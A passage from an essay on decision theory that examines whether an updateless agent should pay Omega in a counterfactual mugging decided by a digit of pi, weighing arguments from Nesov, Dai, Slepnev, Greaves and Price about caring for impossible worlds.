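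Another commenter suggested a procedure that fits this distinction. When the agent proves something, it strikes the excluded worlds off its list and runs the same updateless choice on what is left. To see how this works, suppose that Omega tosses a fair coin and asks for $100 on tails. On heads, it rewards an agent that would have paid on tails, and the reward is $10,000 if some distant digit of pi is even and $50 if it is odd. The agent sees tails and then works out the digit. If the digit is even, the agent strikes off the odd-digit worlds but keeps the heads world, so paying is worth

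0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and it pays. If the digit is odd, paying is worth

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25,

and it refuses. An agent that also updated on the coin would refuse either way.

In this example, it would make no difference if the agent kept the worlds it ruled out, because what it does after proving one parity doesn't affect what it receives under the other. With the logical coin, Omega's payment if the digit is odd depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. The agent has to decide whether the excluded worlds still count only in cases like this.

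One participant doubted that the two kinds of ignorance differ at all. If a physical fact is locked in a safe whose combination can be found by solving a mathematical problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels exactly like not knowing the solution. Nesov mostly agreed that mathematical ignorance resembles ignorance about what the worlds are like, but he answered that it does not resemble ignorance about one's location, the kind that updateless reasoning was built to handle. He also conceded that there is no clear dividing line, since whether an observation is like a box or a calculator depends on how someone has defined the collection of worlds and the prior over it.

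This concession limits the argument. A designer could put odd-digit worlds into the collection at the start, and then the agent would learn only which part of the collection it was in from a proof that the digit is even. Nesov's distinction shows why an agent should refuse to pay if its collection contains only possible worlds, but that restriction needs a separate defence. Nesov also did not know how an agent that has not yet done the calculation should balance its present view of the whole strategy against the views it can foresee holding after each result. He wrote only that in this puzzle the answer "seems to be" not to pay.

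### What both parties can compute

Nesov also argued for refusing by appealing to coordination, in a thread about a bargain that Dai had devised. In that bargain, a digit of pi decides whether an AI that makes paperclips or one that makes staples controls the universe. Nesov describes updateless choice as a way for agents in different worlds to settle on a joint strategy. They choose the strategy using only what they all know, and each agent then uses its own information to work out what the strategy requires it to do. They need this shared knowledge when they choose, but they need not have had an earlier chance to make a commitment together.

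In the ordinary mugging, the agent that sees tails and its counterpart that sees heads differ only in that one piece of information. Without it they face the same problem, and paying is the better joint strategy. But when the coin is logical, such as the parity of a digit of pi, the result is available to both. If both can compute that the digit is even, Nesov argues, they may use this in choosing their strategy, which will then favour the world that the digit permits. The agent therefore keeps its $100. Nesov was willing to assume that the other party exists in some abstract sense, perhaps with measure zero, but it would still have nothing to offer the agent.

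The argument depends on the counterpart computing the same digit. A participant in the discussion of the 2012 post noted that the even-digit and odd-digit worlds look equally impossible from each other. If the counterpart computes an even digit, it is not in an odd-digit world. If it computes an odd one, the two parties do not share the digit and cannot use it to choose a joint strategy. Nesov's argument works only for someone who has already declined to accept the odd-digit world as described.

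A different objection troubled Nesov. Another participant asked him to consider a case in which Omega describes the game before you can compute the digit, and offers to replace you with an agent that will cooperate later. Accepting seems right, since you give each result an even chance and cooperation has the higher expected value. Nesov wavered. At one point he held that there was no problem, because the large gain was available only while the winner did not know it had won. In the end, he wrote that he was confused and no longer knew the correct decision or how to think about such decisions. The other participant admitted to similar confusion.

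He was confused that "knowledge of a fact turns a problem into one of lower expected utility", whatever the fact turns out to be. The same thing happens in the mugging. To an agent that has not computed the digit, the policy of paying is worth $4,950. Suppose it then learns the digit and follows Nesov's argument. If the digit is even, it refuses and gets nothing. If the digit is odd, it also gets nothing, because Omega predicts that it would have refused on an even one. Either way, computing the digit has lost it an expected $4,950. In ordinary decisions, free information cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, since the agent could always ignore it. Here Omega rewards the agent only if its policy is to pay despite the proof, and Nesov's argument rules out that policy.

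Nesov wondered whether the problem involves a second pair of agents, who know that they are impossible and must also take part in the coordination. He compared them to a theory consisting of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, plus the claim that those axioms are inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, that claim is false, but the enlarged theory is still consistent and one can reason within it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because if the millionth digit is even, adding "the digit is odd" to Peano arithmetic produces a contradiction, although finding it may take a long calculation.

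His confusion does not refute the coordination argument. An agent can lose by knowing something and still be right about what to do once it knows. But the argument gives an agent that has not yet done the calculation a strong reason to want its later self to reject it.

### Caring about branches that are all real

These arguments rest on the idea that caring needs an object. In a stricter version of this idea, the object must also exist. In the discussion under *Why does the universe that we live in look like a giant computer?*, one participant proposed defining preferences without mentioning the real world, then letting any convenient mathematical structure stand in for it. Another replied that this sidesteps too much, because their own preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality.

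Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, develops a form of the caring reading that meets the demand. Her subject is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In standard quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each measurement outcome as the squared size of a number called its amplitude. But in the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome is certain to happen in some branch, so it is hard to see what these probabilities could be probabilities of.

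Greaves accepts that the observer is not uncertain. If Alice is about to measure the spin of a particle, she knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and there is no further fact about which of them she will be. Greaves argues that Alice can still use decision theory because she cares about her future selves. The degree to which she cares about each branch plays the role of its probability in her decisions. Price (2008) reports in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that Greaves calls this a "caring measure".

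Greaves gives the example of a form that Alice may sign before the measurement. If she signs, the spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and the spin-down successor gets chocolate. If she does not sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the spin-down branch has weight 0.7, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so Alice should sign. According to Greaves, this is because Alice cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not because she thinks that successor is more likely to be real.

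This caring measure resembles Dai's caring weights but is better supported. Alice has a reason to care about both successors because both will exist and both will be her future selves. She also doesn't get to choose the weights. Greaves holds that a rational agent cares about branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes, and is prepared to accept this as something close to a basic principle of rationality. Greaves rejects caring equally about every branch, though it sounds fairer, because branches have no sharp boundaries and there is no definite number of them to share the caring among.

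Price thinks the reality of the branches counts against her view. He writes that the only constraint decision theory places on what agents care about is "that it be real". If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the whole branching universe is real, so a rational agent may have preferences about the whole that do not come from a weighted sum over its branches. It might care about fairness, for example. Price imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that surgeons will replace it by copying his entire body and taking a leg from the copy. He would then be much less happy with the operation, and he would not feel better on hearing that the legless twin will wake up in a branch with very low weight. Similarly, Alice might decline to have one successor eat olives so that another can have chocolate, whatever the weights.

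Price then asks why weight should matter at all. In an ordinary risky operation, a patient more or less ignores the possible self who wakes up with no legs. Price thinks this is because the patient is confident that this person will never exist, and nobody has a duty of care to a "Man Who Never Was". He calls this the Credence-Existence Link. Probability measures confidence about who will exist, and existence gives a person a claim on our concern. In the many-worlds case, the person in the low-weight branch will certainly exist, and their pain will be real. Greaves needs a reason to discount that pain even though it is certain to happen, and Price does not think she has one.

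This is a serious objection to the claim that rationality requires the Born weights. It is weaker against Dai, who lets the weights be arbitrary values. Price says that decision theory does not tell agents which real things to care about, so an agent that just happens to care less about some branches is rational by Price's standard. But Dai's reading is vulnerable to Price's other point, about people who never exist.

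### What is left when nothing branches

If an agent can care only about what exists, whether it should pay Omega depends on what exists. The table shows whether the coin outcome in which Omega pays the $10,000 exists under each of four views of reality.

| What is real | Quantum coin | Deterministic coin | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | No | No | No |
| Every branch of one quantum universe | Yes | In a negligible fraction of branches | No |
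| Every possible world | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impossible worlds too | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reading Dai favours in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* belongs in the third row, the only one where the existence requirement clearly separates an ordinary coin from a digit of pi. Someone who believes in a single world has no more reason to pay for the sake of a person who would have existed if a coin had landed heads than for one who would have existed if a digit had been odd, because on Price's account neither person ever existed. Price leaves open how his restriction to real things would apply to possible worlds under different understandings of them, and says in a footnote that the question would take him too far from his subject.

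The existence requirement gives a quick argument against caring about the odd-digit world, but an agent that relies on it and still wants to pay in Nesov's original mugging has to believe that all possible worlds are real. Most people who find it reasonable to pay after an ordinary coin toss probably haven't committed to that belief.

The other cases also lack much of the support that physics gives Greaves. With a quantum coin, physics supplies both the people to care about and the weights. With a deterministic coin, Dai's agent has to assume that the people exist, and its weights are a matter of taste. With a digit of pi, nobody lives in a world where the digit is different unless impossible worlds exist, and the agent has only a number in its prior.

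### Caring about what does not exist

One reply is that existence was never important. A dialogue posted on LessWrong in 2014 begins with a made-up claim about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change from step to step by a fixed rule. The claim is that creatures have evolved from a certain starting pattern and built a civilisation, which is now in danger of destroying itself. One speaker hopes they survive, and keeps hoping after the other says the simulation has been cancelled, because the rule and the starting pattern determine what happens to the creatures whether or not anybody runs the program.

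The hopeful speaker does not think that "existence" refers to anything real. Believers in existence can say that simple worlds are more likely to exist, while the speaker just cares more about those worlds and claims that all the same decisions follow. When a reader asked how one could then say that Paris exists and Minas Tirith, a city in Tolkien's novels, does not, the answer was that "exists" means being in the part of the universe that we can see. Another reader was unconvinced and asked what would follow if some things really did exist. Learning that existence meant nothing would change how that reader cared about things.

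The dialogue makes a fair case that one can care about something without believing that it exists, but that case doesn't cover the odd-digit world. The speaker cares about what follows from a set of mathematical rules. The rule and the starting pattern determine whether the creatures survive, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. If a calculation showed that they all die, the speaker would presumably be disappointed, but nothing in the dialogue suggests that the speaker would then give up money to benefit survivors in a history that the rule doesn't produce.

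Extended modal realism, a view associated with the philosopher Takashi Yagisawa, accepts the existence requirement but holds that the odd-digit world meets it, because impossible worlds exist as well as possible ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *suffering of the nonexistent*, raises a similar objection to an argument that all possible worlds exist, asking why anybody should think that only logically possible entities exist. That question alone is not a reason to believe in impossible ones. If impossible worlds do exist, Price's standard allows an agent to care about them. But they presumably include some where Omega rewards people for paying and some where it punishes them, and the claim that they all exist does not determine how much the agent should care about each kind.

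The last reply is that people ordinarily care about many things that never come about. *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* starts from a child its author may never have, and says it is monstrous not to care about one's children. People can care about a child before it exists, but that concern is at least partly about what may happen. Most people who learned that they would never have children would stop saving for school fees, even if they kept grieving. The post also discusses only possible people, though some of them are in worlds with no causal connection to ours.

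A commenter in another thread claimed to have preferences about "all kinds of impossible things", such as cooperating with copies of oneself while knowing that both copies would defect. People may well have such wishes, as when a mathematician wishes that a false conjecture had been true. But wishing that something impossible were true is different from caring how people fare in a situation where it is true, and Omega is asking the agent to spend $100 for the sake of people in such a situation.

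But if caring needs no existing object, Price's remark about the Man Who Never Was gives the agent no reason to refuse, with either kind of coin. The type-error objection is stronger, because it requires only that there be a structure for the agent to care about, physically real or not. The speaker in the 2014 dialogue cares about such structures. To defeat the objection, someone would have to show that an agent can care about a description that no structure fits.

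Nesov's distinction between location and mathematical fact then depends on which worlds the designer may include in the collection. If every world has to be a consistent structure, a proof still removes worlds and the agent still refuses. If the designer can include whatever they care about, the distinction does not rule out a world with an odd digit. Giving up existence affects the coordination argument least, since Nesov had already granted the counterpart an abstract existence with no weight. That argument would fail if an agent could give weight to a counterpart that correctly computes an odd digit. The agent and the counterpart would then have to choose their joint strategy without using the digit, and if the two parities had equal weight, they would choose to pay.

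## The case that caring extends to mathematically impossible worlds

Nesov made his coordination argument in reply to a bargain that Dai described in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible exist. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the paperclip maximiser in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staples maximiser in control. The paperclip maximiser confirms on its own calculator that the digit is odd.

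A staples maximiser then asks the paperclip maximiser to hand over the universe, arguing that before they knew the digit, both would have wanted to agree that whoever ended up in control would give the universe to the other. The table shows what the two policies are worth to the paperclip maximiser if it gives equal weight to the digit being even and being odd.

| What both agents do when in control | Digit odd (actual) | Digit even (impossible) | Value by the prior weights |
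|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | None | ½ × 10¹⁰ |
| Hand over control | None | 10²⁰ paperclips | ½ × 10²⁰ |

The staples maximiser's figures are the same with the parities reversed, so each agent expects ten billion times as much from the swap as from keeping control.

Dai sees a difficulty with either answer the paperclip maximiser might give. If the staples maximiser is right, agents should honour any deal they would have made before they knew some mathematical fact, and Dai asks how far this should go, since one can also imagine deals made by agents who don't yet know that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, it is unclear whether the agent should also reject the swap while it still doesn't know the digit. Rejecting it then gives up nearly all the paperclips the agent could expect. Agreeing at first and refusing later also fails unless something forces the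 agent to keep its word, because a staples maximiser that can foresee the refusal will not hand over anything itself.

One reader could not see how an agent that values only paperclips could conclude that somebody else should run the universe. This is a natural complaint, because handing over control produces no paperclips in the only mathematically possible world. The agent gains paperclips only in the even-digit world, and only if the staples maximiser would have handed over control there. Another reader would agree to the swap only with an agent known to make decisions in the same way. Nesov described the agents' situation before either knows the digit as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

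Dai gives the practical example of two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could agree now on a weighted average of their goals. But they don't yet know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it could serve each goal, which Dai treats as ignorance of logical facts. Anyone who did know would probably think the weights were wrong. They could instead give the AI both sets of goals and let it choose the weights later using a formal bargaining rule. Or they could follow the staples maximiser's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do. Dai does not say which is right. A commenter suggested that a person with conflicting desires faces the same choice, and might do well to leave the conflict unresolved until they know more.

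### An AI that writes its successor

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, turned the staples maximiser's complaint into a general argument, first in a comment under Dai's post and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*. He used the counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, so the actual digit is again even. The argument has five premises:

1. A good decision theory always tells an agent to do what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
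2. Committing oneself in advance is like being an AI that writes another program, its successor, to face Omega in its place. The AI that writes the program receives the winnings and bears the losses.
3. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but its successor will be able to.
4. The AI has to settle only one bit of the successor's design, which is whether to pay or refuse when Omega asks.
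5. Settling that bit is the same as accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 will accept this bet, because its expected value is $4,950. The bet breaks even when the probability of an odd digit is 1/101, or just under 1%, so even an AI that was 98% sure of an even digit should accept. The AI that accepts therefore writes a successor that pays. The premise about commitments implies that an agent should also pay if it has learned the digit without ever writing a successor.

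Slepnev infers that an updateless agent needs a fixed logical prior, a record of its creator's "logical degrees of caring" that it keeps regardless of what it later proves. He concludes that such an agent cares about impossible worlds. He does not start from any liking for such worlds, and he asks readers whether the conclusion can be avoided.

The argument relies on reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace itself with one that decides differently. An AI that refuses to pay Omega once it knows the digit is not reflectively consistent, because at any time before it can compute the digit, it would prefer a successor that pays.

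### Whether the premises hold

Readers of Slepnev's post asked whether anyone had proved that agents do better by always doing what they would have committed to. One person replied that no proof can cover every case, because a universe might punish agents for making commitments. Another thought the principle was obviously right but hard to state formally, and suggested that problems where the agent knows more than Omega might be exceptions. The premise therefore works well in many puzzles but has no general proof.

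Most people who want an agent to pay after an ordinary coin toss rely on this rule or something close to it, so they can't simply drop it when the coin is mathematical. Nesov restricted the rule instead, because his coordination argument allows agents to use knowledge of the digit that they now share. The rule does not by itself determine whether "what it would have committed to" refers to an agent that knows the digit or one that doesn't, and the decision here depends on which is meant.

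Treating a commitment like the writing of a successor program is fairly harmless, because an AI that can rewrite its own code can commit itself by doing so. The premise about computing power limits the argument more than it may seem to. An AI that could compute the digit while writing the program would see that it was even and have no reason to make the program pay. One commenter noted that if the coin were as simple as "1 ≠ 1", an ordinary agent would not have committed itself in advance, so it is unclear whether an updateless agent should cooperate either. The argument therefore supports paying only when whoever wrote the program did not know the mathematical fact. Such facts may still include some that later seem trivial. When a reader objected that nobody would need to accept bargains conditional on 2 + 2 = 5, the reply was that some bargains will involve future versions of oneself who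 find today's hard facts just as obvious.

The most specific objection was to the premise that the AI settles only one bit. Nesov argued that the successor need not always pay or always refuse. The successor's author can't calculate the digit but can refer to it, and so can write a program that calculates the digit and acts on the result. A policy can specify different actions for different observations, and it can do the same for mathematical facts that the successor will learn later. Slepnev at first thought that this refuted his argument.

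He changed his mind after a reply from Tyrrell McAllister. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so a successor that receives the request can infer that the digit is even. An instruction that begins "if Omega asks and the digit is even" covers the same situation as one that begins "if Omega asks". The other possible instruction, for when Omega asks and the digit is odd, would never apply. The author therefore has only one bit to settle after all.

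This reply depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega predicts the successor by running a copy of it, telling the copy that the digit is even and waiting to see whether it pays. The copy can do the calculation and discover that Omega has lied. In that case, the instruction for "Omega asks and the digit is odd" does apply, inside the simulation. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. Against an Omega that simulates in this way, the program would refuse on an even digit and lose nothing, and its copy would pay on an odd digit and earn the prize. Its expected value is

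0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 0 = $5,000,

which is $50 more than always paying is worth.

Omega can prevent this by asking instead what the program would do if its calculation gave an even digit. The commenter's program would refuse to pay, so it gets no prize, and only programs that pay on an even digit get one. This is closer to the original rules, which make the prize depend on what the agent would do on an even digit, not on how it reacts to a false announcement. It also requires Omega to consider a mathematically impossible result. McAllister's reply works if Omega can do that, but not if Omega merely runs an honest copy of the program.

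Nesov then accepted that there was just one bit, but he thought it should be "don't cooperate", because the request, like a proof, reveals which worlds there are. That is how it looks to the successor once Omega has asked. But the author has to choose the bit without having received a request or knowing the digit. Paying is still the better policy from that position, so Nesov's answer does not show that the author should write a program that refuses.

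Settling the bit is the same as taking a bet only for an author that cannot compute the digit. If somebody offers the successor the bet directly, with the same stakes, the successor should calculate the digit and accept only if it is odd. That policy is worth $5,000 to the author, against $4,950 for accepting without calculating. The mugging has the same payoffs for the author, but knowing the digit doesn't help the successor there. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written the following year, Slepnev wants an agent that pays in the mugging but still calculates the digit for a straight bet. So an agent with fixed logical weights must still use its calculations wherever its author would have wanted it to. The workshop participants then looked for a formal weighting of theories, including inconsistent ones, that would produce this behaviour.

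Another way out is to deny that an agent should have probabilities for digits of pi at all. In his comment under Dai's post, Slepnev granted that the argument might only show that it is "weird" to represent mathematical uncertainty in this way. But an agent that consistently refused to assign these probabilities would also have to give up ordinary bets on digits, such as a chance to win $10,000 at the risk of $100 on a digit it couldn't predict. Very few people would accept that to avoid paying Omega, and any rule that lets the agent take such bets will probably also let it prefer a successor that pays.

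The premises therefore hold up fairly well for the case they describe, in which the author is ignorant, Omega can consider false results, and the successor has to meet a request that arises only if the digit is even.

### What the successor has reason to do

It might be right for an author to write a program that pays even if the program has no reason of its own to pay. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev thought that logical priors were very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but he noted that Dai was asking what decision theory to follow oneself, which seemed much harder.

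*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a later LessWrong essay, illustrates the gap with blackmail. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, and would not have made it without predicting that you would pay. Nearly everyone agrees that if you get the chance in advance, you should make yourself someone who refuses. The essay objects that this advice does not clearly apply to someone who receives the threat without having thought about the matter before, or to an AI that its makers have just switched on. If they refuse, Omega publishes the information, and it is too late for them to benefit from being someone nobody blackmails.

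The same objection applies to Slepnev's argument. A person who bets $100 on a digit and loses hands over the money because they agreed to, and nobody explains the payment by saying that they care about a world where the digit is different. The successor in Slepnev's story has less reason to pay than this person, because only its author made an agreement. An agent that meets Omega without warning, as Nesov's original puzzle requires, doesn't even have an author's agreement to honour unless its author anticipated the case.

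The AI that writes the successor gives an odd digit a probability of 1/2 because, for all it knows, the digit is odd. It wants the $10,000 in case the real world is the one where Omega pays, and it need not care what happens in a world that mathematics rules out. But the successor that best serves this AI must act as if both parities mattered, even after one of them has turned out to be impossible. The weights that Slepnev calls degrees of caring start as the AI's uncertainty about the digit, and they become something like caring only when the AI fixes them in a successor that no longer has that uncertainty.

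One might answer that the author should make the successor care because the author cannot write down every instruction in advance. Nesov gave this as a reason why explicit commitments handle such problems poorly, since an agent would have to make them early enough to affect every relevant event and plan each detail beforehand. With a fixed set of weights, the successor can work out what the author would have agreed to in cases the author never considered. This is a good reason to build logical weights into an AI, but it treats them as a convenient way to store the author's wishes, and a long enough list of instructions would work equally well.

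Another argument that the successor should care about impossible worlds relies on reading prior weights as degrees of caring. Agents generally have reason to protect their goals, since a successor with different goals will bring about different things. On this reading, an agent that drops the odd-digit world after a proof has changed what it cares about, and its earlier self should resist this as it would any other change of goals. The argument works only if the 0.5 was a degree of caring in the first place. In Dai's 2009 algorithm, it is a belief that comes from mathematical intuition, and an agent that revises a belief still has the same goals.

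Binding and caring may differ less in practice. The participant who pressed Nesov about the paperclip bargain pointed out that an agent following Dai's original theory would accept Omega's offer to replace it with one that hands over control, while an agent following a later version, UDT2, would hand over control without needing to change. The two differ only when the agent has had no chance to rewrite itself before it can calculate the digit. Slepnev hoped for a theory that gives the right answer in that case too, because a main attraction of updateless theories was that agents would not have to make commitments in advance.

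One commenter wasn't troubled by an agent that finds itself refusing to pay. In the commenter's view, its designers were probably luckier than they deserved, because the agent keeps money that a better design would have made it pay, but the agent should still modify itself, and anything it builds, to act more as updateless theory recommends in future. This seems a consistent response to Slepnev's argument. An agent can keep its $100 over a digit it already knows and still make itself pay over every digit it has yet to calculate. Reflective consistency gives it a strong reason to make that change, but no reason to pay over the digit it knows.

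Slepnev's argument thus gives designers a reason to build agents that behave as if they cared about impossible worlds. Showing that an agent that already knows the digit should care about them requires a different kind of argument.

### An agent that values contradictory worlds

A commenter under *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* defended such caring without bringing in successors. The commenter adopted Dai's reading of probability as a degree of caring. On this reading, Nesov keeps control of the universe because he doesn't care about worlds in which mathematics fails. This is his preference, and other people may not share it.

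The commenter then asked how an agent that did care about such worlds would act. The paperclip maximiser in Dai's story knows that the digit is odd. Suppose that she is also "a valuer of contradictory worlds" who gives the odd-digit and even-digit worlds roughly equal weight. The even-digit world is impossible for Nesov, but the commenter wrote that it "isn't impossible for her", because she has not assigned it zero weight. On this account, what is possible depends on an agent's initial weights. If the paperclip maximiser also expects the staples maximiser to hand over control in the even-digit world, she can hand over control in this one.

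Her weights do not in fact have to be anywhere near equal. Let w be her weight on the even-digit world, and suppose the staples maximiser is certain to reciprocate. If she values every paperclip equally, handing over control is better when

w × 10²⁰ > (1 − w) × 10¹⁰,

which is true as soon as w is larger than about one in ten billion. The size of her weight matters more if she cares less about each additional paperclip. Another participant noticed an inclination to value paperclips on a logarithmic scale when the uncertainty was mathematical, so that each tenfold increase counts the same. On that scale 10²⁰ paperclips are worth only twice as much as 10¹⁰. If no paperclips count as zero, she should hand over control only if w is above 1/3.

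If an agent values every paperclip equally, her decision depends almost entirely on whether she gives an impossible world a weight of exactly zero, so treating that weight as a matter of preference leaves almost the whole decision to that preference. Valuing every paperclip equally also makes her easy to manipulate. If she will give up a universe for a weight of one in a billion, she also has to consider other impossible worlds, including some where the staples maximiser takes control and gives nothing back. The commenter assumed that the staples maximiser would reciprocate, and acknowledged that Dai's post had not stated this explicitly.

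The valuer can say that the digit is odd and win any straight bet on it, just like the agent that Slepnev wanted. Her choices all follow from one fixed set of weights, so a proof about the digit never makes her regret an earlier policy, and she has no wish to replace herself with an agent that decides differently. In this sense she can coherently give up control, without the conflict between earlier and later selves that makes refusal uncomfortable. Anyone who calls her irrational has to find fault with her weights, but Dai preferred the caring reading because it tolerates arbitrary weights.

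But "isn't impossible for her" is a stronger claim than this. A contradictory description remains contradictory when she gives it positive weight, so the type-error objection still applies to her. She has consistent preferences among policies, but she has not yet identified what she cares about in the even-digit world.

The commenter described how one could calculate what happens in a mathematically impossible world. People already work out what would happen in ordinary counterfactual worlds, and the commenter felt that being able to do so makes those worlds more real to us. For the even-digit world, one would run through Omega's reasoning, changing only the answer to the question about the digit, and then see which policy does best. In later comments, this became forcing the calculation of "1 + 1" to output 5 while somehow keeping that result out of proofs that 3 − 1 = 2. The calculation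 seems easy enough for the paperclip bargain, where the digit appears to affect only which universe Omega makes and who controls it.

The commenter was not confident that it would work elsewhere. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner who assumes the digit is even and follows every consequence can prove that each policy is best. The commenter suggested that one might care about worlds where mathematics "explodes" in this way, but could not visualise them. Other impossible worlds might have no stable mathematical truths at all. Comparisons of value between those worlds and ours would then fail, and the commenter could not think of a sensible course of action. When another reader could not follow the idea, the commenter replied that there was no formal theory behind it.

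The commenter saw one practical use for the idea. An AI with faulty hardware may draw false mathematical conclusions and still have to reason about a world whose mathematics differs from them. That is a good reason to develop methods for reasoning under false mathematical assumptions. But such an AI is trying to learn about the real world, where its conclusions are wrong, so it doesn't need to care about anyone in the world those conclusions describe.

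*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* raises an objection that applies to the valuer. It accepts that one could technically justify an updateless choice by saying that the agent just cares about other realities, without claiming that they are real, but calls this "a formal trick". It argues that nobody cares about something they don't believe at gut level to be real in some way. In the comments, Dai wrote that updatelessness about what one has observed fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but that it is "pretty unclear what metaphysics makes sense" for updatelessness about what one has proved.

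The charge of trickery rests on a claim about what people can care about, and people vary in this. In the 2014 dialogue about creatures in the Game of Life, one speaker cared about them without thinking that existence meant anything. An AI might also have whatever weights its designer chose, regardless of anyone's gut feelings. But the commenter who proposed the valuer did not claim to be one. They wrote that their whole comment felt "silly and wrong", called it an example of diseased thinking with no connection to reality, and hoped somebody would offer a more sensible interpretation.

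## Reasons to pay that need no care for impossible worlds

Other contributors to the LessWrong discussions thought that an agent could have good reason to pay Omega when the coin is a digit of pi, without caring about any world where that digit is different. These reasons depend on facts that descriptions of the logical coin usually omit, such as whether Omega plays the same game with other digits and how it chose this one.

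### Games with other digits

In the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post, one commenter considered Dai's bargain, in which a digit of pi puts either a paperclip maximiser or a staples maximiser in control of a universe. The commenter assumed that Omega plays such games in a vast number of mathematically possible universes, and that the roles are reversed in almost exactly half of them. A paperclip maximiser that hands over control gets no paperclips in its own universe. But the staples maximisers in control elsewhere reason the same way, and each hands over a universe that can produce ten billion times as many paperclips as the paperclip maximiser gave up.

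The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose Omega plays it once for each of the first ten decimal digits of pi, 1415926535. Three of these digits are even and seven are odd. An agent that always pays loses $100 three times and receives $10,000 seven times, for a total of $69,700, while an agent that refuses gets nothing. Nobody has proved that half of pi's digits are odd in the long run, but about half of the digits computed so far are, and paying is profitable as long as more than one digit in 101 is odd.

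The $69,700 total includes only money that changes hands in games that really take place, so it avoids an objection to the usual argument for paying. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* has the reader judge the payment from before the toss, when paying has an expected value of $4,950. In a later debate, one critic called this kind of argument circular, because it justifies counting the heads world with an average that already counts it.

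The total gives the agent a reason to pay in a particular game only if refusing in that game would affect the others, which it usually would. If an agent refuses because it has proved that the digit is even, its reason applies to every even digit, so Omega can expect it to refuse every time and will never award the prize. To refuse for only one even digit, the agent would need a reason that doesn't apply to the others.

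Card players already reason like this. Suppose Alice receives a High or a Low card with equal chances and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability that she holds High, and he does best by being honest. Alice loses the square of the probability he states. If she always shows a Low card, she loses nothing when she has one, but Bob will know that a hidden card is High, so she loses 1 whenever she has a High card, for an average loss of 1/2. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 1/4 every time.

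The commenter who suggested a game like this as a more realistic mugging noted that a pseudorandom number generator could deal the cards. Each card would then be the result of a fixed calculation, a mathematical fact that neither player can predict. When Alice gets a Low card, the calculation could not have dealt her a High one, but she still hides the card because she actually holds High in other deals. Another participant replied that in a single game she has little reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is good at predicting her.

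Critics object that bringing in other games changes the problem. Under Dai's post, one participant compared the paperclip maximiser to an algorithm that takes all of any pie it finds. The algorithm works well for getting a particular pie but badly for dividing all possible pies at once, which is a different problem. The participant thought cooperation was right only if the thought experiment can't be separated from its other instances, in which case its author should restate it to include them. The commenter who discussed the many universes agreed that cooperation follows if the instances belong together, but admitted being confused about what to do if they don't.

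That commenter also saw that the argument depends on what the agents want. One agent might maximise paperclips minus staples while its opponent maximises staples minus paperclips. Whatever one gains in its own universe, the other gains in a mirror-image universe, so swapping control benefits neither overall.

The hardest case for this approach is an agent that cares about only one world program, in which Omega always uses the millionth digit of pi. Someone raised this case in the 2012 discussion, and the reply was that we would have to know where the program came from. If another being wrote it, we can ask why that being chose the millionth digit. If the program is the laws of physics, the digit is like an ordinary coin toss, but the writer of the reply thought the mugging was a very poor model of any likely laws of physics. This suggests that the case is improbable, but it doesn't settle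 what the agent should do in it. If the digit is even and there are no other games, the policy of paying loses $100 in total.

The other digits can still explain why the agent gave each parity a probability of 0.5. A LessWrong contributor proposed treating the 1,253,725,569th digit as one of the many digits whose values one doesn't know, since its position makes no difference until one has evidence about that digit. This is a sensible way to get a probability before doing the calculation, but in the single-program case the other digits supply only that probability, and the agent never earns $10,000 from any of them.

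### How Omega chose the digit

Nesov noted in 2009 that choosing the digit's position at random is just like tossing a coin. A commenter on Slepnev's post argued that with a logical coin, one cannot ignore how Omega chooses. The result of a quantum coin doesn't depend on what Omega wants, but Omega might have looked for a digit of pi it knew to be even in order to collect $100.

The commenter's remedy was for Omega to toss a coin to decide whether to check the digit for oddness or for evenness. Suppose an even digit wins the prize on heads and brings a request for money on tails. The millionth digit of pi is even in the story, so Omega asks for $100 on tails, and on heads it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is again worth $4,950, and pi is the same in both branches.

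Another participant objected that quantum randomness is irrelevant to decision theory and asked what the commenter would say in a deterministic universe. The commenter replied that some cryptographic scheme could presumably provide the same guarantee. Such a scheme could show that Omega had not rigged the game, but it would not create a branch in which somebody receives the prize, as a quantum toss does. In a deterministic universe, an agent that cares only about what exists would therefore need another reason to pay, such as Dai's assumption that all possible worlds are real.

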